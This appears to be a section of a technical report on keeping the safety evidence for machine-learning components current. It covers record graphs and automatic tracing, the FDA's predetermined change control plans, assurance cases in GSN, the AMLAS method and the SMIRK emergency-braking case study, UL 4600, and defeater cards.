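### Graphs of records and automatic tracing

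Much of the difficulty is that the records sit in different tools. The requirements may be in a database, the architecture in a SysML tool, the images in a data store and the training runs in a log. Ryś, Lima and colleagues (2025) say in *Model management to support systems engineering workflows using ontology-based knowledge graphs* that product lifecycle software records versions and simple relations, but usually focuses on design drawings. Its links are often hard-coded, so engineers need more code to follow a chain of them.

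One proposal is a graph in which each node is a record, a version or an activity, and each link has a defined meaning. When engineers run a workflow, the system adds the run's inputs and outputs to the graph. Software can then infer dependencies from the links. For example, if a camera took the pictures in a data set, and a training run used that data set to produce the model RD-14, then RD-14 depends on the camera. If the camera is replaced, one query could list every model and test result that depends on the old one.

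Ryś and colleagues used the system while developing a smart sensor for a drivetrain, and report that it helped with storage and versioning and reduced the time spent finding information. They present it as a general way to manage engineering models and experiments. The trial is encouraging for searching and repeating work, but provides no evidence about updating a learned component.

*ProMoTA* (Mustafiz, Mijalkovic and Challenger, 2026) presents a framework that automates tracing in projects where programs turn an abstract model into more detailed models and finally into code. Each time a rule turns one element into another, the framework records the pair, then joins the records into a chain. One module follows the chain forwards to find what a change affects, and another follows it back to find where a piece of code came from. The paper demonstrates the framework on a wireless sensor network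 application, not on a learned component.

The approach depends on rules that turn specific elements into other specific elements. It might therefore suit the conversion of a trained model, in which a program translates each layer into a section of code. It is of little use for training, because every picture may affect every weight. With 60,000 pictures and 22 million weights, the trace would have about 1.3 trillion links, none of them informative to an engineer.

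Teams may also ask a language model to suggest links or find outdated documents. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but should be qualified if safety work relies on unverified output. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, also lists a draft appendix to ISO 22440 on classifying and qualifying AI tools. A reviewer can check a suggested link in a minute or two, but if the tool also marks, say, 5,000 other records as unaffected, checking them means repeating most of the analysis, so teams would be most tempted to accept those results unverified.

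### Feeding service data back

All these tools start from a known change. Conditions in service can also stop matching the records without anyone deciding to change the system, for example when an airport replaces its runway lights.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that the two studies by EASA and Daedalean left changes after certification for later work. Christensen and colleagues would add an operations phase to the W-shaped process, borrowing from DevOps, in which software teams release updates often and learn from how people use them. Information from service could lead the team to reconsider the component's requirements, data and design. The component's detailed requirements could change, but the high-level requirements would stay fixed so that separately developed parts still fit together.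 Hardware would have to change more slowly than software because an airline cannot replace it as easily.

Christensen and colleagues illustrate the framework with example systems. Following one component through a real update and reporting the cost of the new verification would provide good evidence for the framework. The service data can also be incomplete. If the recorder saves pictures only when the monitor rejects the detector's answer, the team will never see the wrong answers that the monitor accepted, and retraining on the saved pictures will not correct them.

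### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators have gone furthest in allowing frequent updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. In 2020 the FDA authorised AI software for guiding heart ultrasound scans, along with such a plan. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

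Under the guidance, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, which must keep the device within its intended use
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together

For example, the manufacturer of the software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The protocol could require a test on 300 new scans from that scanner. The retrained version would have to find at least 92% of small tumours and lose no more than one percentage point on any older scanner. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals, and a version that outlines tumours in another organ needs a new submission.

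The wording of the last criterion matters because if the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before it, eight updates could each lose a point and leave the software eight points worse on an older scanner. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. The assessment of combined effects should catch this kind of problem.

The British *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* (June 2026) explains why ordinary change rules suit AI devices poorly. Those rules depend partly on whether a modification is significant enough to need reassessment, but retraining may affect clinical results in ways that are not immediately apparent, while the device's intended purpose stays the same. According to the report, it is particularly important for manufacturers to define in advance how they will control changes. Similarly, under the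 EU's AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance and documented for the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is also drafting common guidance, the *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

One advantage of a plan made in advance over a later impact analysis is that the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria before seeing the results. Such plans work best for recurring changes that engineers can test in the same way each time. An airline whose detector is trained on 65 known airports could plausibly write one for adding the next airport, with a set number of approaches in each kind of light and weather. A plan is much less useful for correcting an unforeseen failure, because engineers could not have known which tests the correction would need.

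## Assurance cases that connect the evidence

In an assurance case, also called a safety case, engineers explain why the evidence shows that a product is safe, and attach that evidence. Records can be up to date without giving this explanation. For example, a trace matrix shows that test slice TS-11 belongs to requirement MLC-7, but not why a good result on TS-11 means that the detector will find runways in service. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, treats the safety argument as a separate document because a collection of test reports does not show how each one helps to reduce risk. The lane-centring requirements described earlier included some of this reasoning, in a paragraph justifying each trace link.

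### Claim, strategy, evidence and assumption

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a standard shape for each kind of element. The table gives part of such an argument, in words, for RD-16, a later version of the imaginary runway detector.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The RD-16 inference model finds the runway in at least 95% of dusk pictures taken from three miles away |
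| Strategy | Estimate the rate in service from the rate on pictures the developers never used |
| Evidence | RD-16 found the runway in 1,164 of the 1,200 pictures in TS-11 (97%) |
| Assumption | The 1,200 pictures are independent and represent the dusk approaches the aircraft will fly |

A reviewer can now challenge the assumption that the pictures are independent. If they are, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 96%. If they instead came from 40 approaches with 30 pictures each, and results from the same approach have a correlation of 0.3, the set gives only as much information as about 124 independent pictures. At the same confidence level, the team could then say only that the rate is above about 93%, which is not enough for the claim, even though the trace matrix would look the same in both cases.

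An assurance argument can be clearly diagrammed and still be unsound. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that notations such as GSN leave the logic of the claims and the scope of the evidence to the analyst. It also warns that different kinds of evidence may not be independent. For example, if the same engineers plan flight tests and simulations from the same incomplete list of conditions, both will miss the same hazard, so they do not support a claim independently.

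### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York has developed a method for building such arguments about learned components, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form, which has six stages, 18 activities and 36 lettered artefacts. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in an argument pattern, an outline with blanks for the details of their own system. The paper's running example is a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car.

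| Stage | Main artefacts | What the stage's argument has to show | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component; scoping argument | The component meets these requirements in its stated surroundings | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements on the model; validation results; requirements argument | The model's requirements capture the intent of the component's | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
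| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; generation log; validation results; data argument | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Remove German signs that UK roads do not have |
| 4. Learning | Model; development log; internal test results; learning argument | The team chose a suitable model and developed it properly | Explain why training starts from a network built for a truck |
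| 5. Verification | Verification results; justification of the verification data; verification argument | The model meets its requirements on data the developers did not use | Add pictures that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | Log of deployment assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results; deployment argument | The safety requirements still hold in the finished system | Repeat the tests after converting the model to a lighter format |

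The top-level scoping claim depends on the requirements argument and the deployment argument. The requirements argument depends in turn on verification. The data and learning arguments support confidence in the data sets and the model. If verification fails, the team returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more pictures or to change the requirements.

The stop-sign example shows why the second stage needs an argument as well as a link. Average precision is a single figure that combines precision and recall over all confidence limits. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms scores 0.90. This meets the model's requirement but not the component's, which is to detect signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues say that the team must show that its threshold satisfies the component's requirements, which it could not do with these figures.

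The data stage has a similar gap. One data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. The example team finds too few pictures with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. That fixes the count for one feature but does not show that the data include heavy rain together with glare and a damaged sign.

AMLAS covers the learned component, and Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must combine it with guidance on the whole system. This matters in hospitals, where the result also depends on what the doctor does with the model's output. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that arguments of this kind do not fully address how clinicians and models interact. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) extends AMLAS with arguments about changes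 in the operating environment, which it says AMLAS does not cover sufficiently. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to models that learn by trial and error.

### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

The most complete public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built in a two-year project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains the full argument for its learned component, and the project also published the code and data. AMLAS's developers gave the team a workshop but did not write the safety case.

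SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A network with about 7.5 million weights then checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. A second network compresses and reconstructs the relevant part of the picture. If the reconstruction is poor, the picture is probably unlike the training data, and SMIRK rejects it. SMIRK applies simple rules as a final check before the car brakes at full power. The design addresses the hazards of missing a pedestrian and of "ghost braking" for something else.

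The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a simulated country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones. The developers trained the model on three of the figures and tested it on two others. Engineers from another company, who had not worked on the model, verified it on the remaining three.

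The project also made a trace matrix linking 12 requirements on the learned component to 19 requirements on the data. A cross in the matrix means only that a data requirement addresses a safety requirement at least partly. The matrix has no column for a twentieth data requirement, that the data contain both positive and negative examples.

The independent engineers tested the pedestrian network on about 209,000 pictures, with and without the check for unfamiliar pictures.

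| Measure | Limit in the test report | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component needs the check to meet the limit on false detections, but the check raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The results by group show that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were pictures of the adult male figure, a construction worker. The three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. If each test figure supplied about a third of the pictures, the component missed the worker in about 8% of his pictures within 50 metres, which is over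 the 7% limit.

The published argument includes a claim that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. The paper examines children as the most troublesome group and shows that the component meets its limits for them, but it does not do the same for the worker. The problem could be serious in use, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, so one mistaken rejection would stop it from braking for that person.

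The limit for sequences is also doubtful. The requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The result with the check is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. This may be only a writing error, but the matrix would not reveal it, because it includes both the requirement and the test.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. The other two also count as passes, because the top safety requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. In one of them, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s and was hit at 15.99 m/s. Hard braking in the second or so before impact should have slowed the car by several metres per second,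 so a reviewer should ask why its speed hardly changed. SMIRK did not brake for any of the plain shapes.

The team could argue that the component met its requirements in the simulator, but not that it would be safe on a road, and it warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what programmers put there, so the network has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All human figures share one radar signature, and all plain shapes share another, simpler one. The industrial partners were also worried about liability and did not want their names attached to particular parts, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what.

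SMIRK is good evidence that an outside team can follow AMLAS from beginning to end. The assurance case is long even for this tiny domain, which suggests how much work a real car would need. SMIRK's openness is also valuable because outsiders can find weaknesses that the team and its reviewers overlooked.

Paterson and colleagues list other uses of AMLAS, including a satellite system that detects wildfires and a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops argument patterns for newer driving systems in which a single model handles vision, language and driving actions.

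### UL 4600 and the 2026 proposals

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires the developer to write a safety case and have independent assessors check it, but it does not prescribe a design process or a number of test miles. It includes long lists of hazards, good practices and known mistakes for the developer to consider. If an item does not apply, the developer can often explain why instead of addressing it.

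The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to claims in the argument. Suppose a developer claims that the car's perception system loses track of a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. If cars in service lose track three times as often, the claim is false, and the developer has to respond even if nobody has been hurt. The standard's main drawback is that the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable, so two cars that both conform may not be equally safe.

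Developers of general-purpose AI have also taken up safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the classical form fits these systems poorly, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They offer templates for claims, arguments and evidence, along with four patterns for recurring problems. In one pattern, for systems with no reliable right answer to test against, the developer compares the AI with whatever it replaces. This comparison can show that the AI is no worse, but not that its error rate is acceptable. In government tenders, their field of application, human assessors might misjudge 10% of bids and the AI 9%, and 9% could still be too high.

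*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how the developers of the most advanced AI models understand safety cases and recommends that they learn from established safety engineering. The established methods are a better fit for a runway detector or a braking system, because engineers know the component's task and can list many of its hazards before training.

### Prescribed objectives and free arguments

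DO-178C and EASA's W-shaped process rely on prescribed objectives. The authority or standards committee decides in advance which activities and records are enough, and the applicant shows that it has completed them. Every applicant gets the same list, and a missing record is easy to spot. An argument takes more skill to review. Companies may defend similar products in quite different ways, and reviewers may disagree about whether a defence succeeds.

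However, a list of objectives is useful only if the people who write it know what makes a product safe. Aviation gained that knowledge for ordinary software over decades, but has little of it for learned components. Paterson and colleagues argue that safety cases suit new technologies with no established practice and widely varying designs, because developers have to explain why their own measures are sufficient. An applicant could respond to EASA's objective on generalisation bounds with one of the uselessly loose bounds described earlier. In a safety case, the applicant would have to state which claim the bound supports, and a reader would soon see that it doesn't support any.

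A prescriptive standard also rests on an argument, but the committee has made it for everyone and often has not written it down, which is why Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the one behind DO-178C. An unwritten argument is tolerable when long experience supports the result, but it is much harder to accept for machine learning, where nobody has that experience yet.

The two approaches can work together. AMLAS prescribes activities and artefacts, and its patterns make different cases easier to compare. A regulator could reasonably require the records that every project needs, such as data versions and an independent test set, and ask for an argument about whatever differs between products, such as why 95% of frames is enough to stop a particular car.

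### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objected to safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. She argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. The best-known example of the problem is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the dangers that destroyed it, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was already safe because of its long service record.

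Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. Another reply is that prescribed objectives do not prevent the bias either, since an engineer who expects a test to pass may stop looking for problems once it does. Independent testing helps under both approaches. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, and Paterson and colleagues want the people who collect the verification data to adopt an adversarial mindset.

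Engineers can also make the search for defeaters part of the case. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For RD-16, one would be that the test pictures might all come from airports with new runway lights. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. Their card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, how the team will respond, and its status, such as open or mitigated.

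One example card concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument depended on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. In some conditions the sensors disagreed, and the drone switched between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card reports that this happened in 15% of 100 test missions. The proposed response is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may reduce glare, but it does not address partial cloud or radar clutter, which the card also lists as causes. A reviewer can notice this gap because the causes and the response are on the same card. The card also lists a remaining risk of missed aircraft, which is still marked "open".

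Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists and answers many minor objections but leaves out the serious ones. A card cannot prevent this. Their evidence comes from case studies, and they have not yet tested the cards with users, so it is not known whether teams that use them find more real problems.

Evidence about safety cases in general is similarly lacking. No published study seems to have compared accident rates for similar products developed with and without them. Such a study would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies that write safety cases also differ in other ways. Even if safety cases halved the accident rate, researchers would need data on about 70 accidents across two groups with equal exposure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Research on AMLAS examines whether people can apply it, which is easier to study. Paterson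 and colleagues are running further case studies, which they expect to provide qualitative insights into how feasible AMLAS is and how clear the resulting safety cases are.

### Updating the argument with the model

An argument about RD-16 does not cover RD-17. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the top claim identify the system and model versions, and that the case state which changes require new validation. If the team retrains the detector, the strategy in the fragment above can stay, but the team has to replace the result from 1,164 pictures because it belongs to the old model. If the airline instead adds ten airports, the model and its test result stay the same, but the assumption that the pictures represent the aircraft's approaches may now be false. Engineers can use change-impact analysis to find the records that a change affects, and then use the argument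 to judge whether the reasoning still holds.

AMLAS applies its deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. Some problems discovered in service require engineers to revisit much earlier stages. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical trials and clinical use, that sometimes correctly classified a sample as cancer but marked too little of the diseased tissue. Nobody had identified that hazard during design, so the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis, which belongs to the first stage of AMLAS, although the model had not changed.

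Teams are more likely to keep an assurance argument up to date if it is connected to their engineering tools. *OntoGSN* (2025) notes that assurance cases remain largely separate from the software they concern, and stores the argument as a graph that other programs can query. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) calculates confidence values for the safety case of an automated parking system's object detector, using evidence about the model and its operation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a broader pattern of "continuous recertification", in which monitoring in service can trigger new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

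Automatic updates work best for numbers. A program can replace 97% with 96% as soon as a new test finishes, but it may not detect that the test pictures no longer resemble the airports in use. An argument whose numbers are always current could therefore give people more confidence than it deserves. Somebody still has to review the assumptions, and a defeater card can help by recording which events should prompt a review.

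This upkeep is hardest when another company controls the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a model without telling the organisation that uses it, so the safety case may describe a version no longer in use. An aircraft manufacturer can avoid this by storing the frozen model on board and checking its digest. A hospital that sends scans to a supplier's online service cannot do that, so its contract should fix the version, or at least require notice of each change and enough time to repeat the tests.
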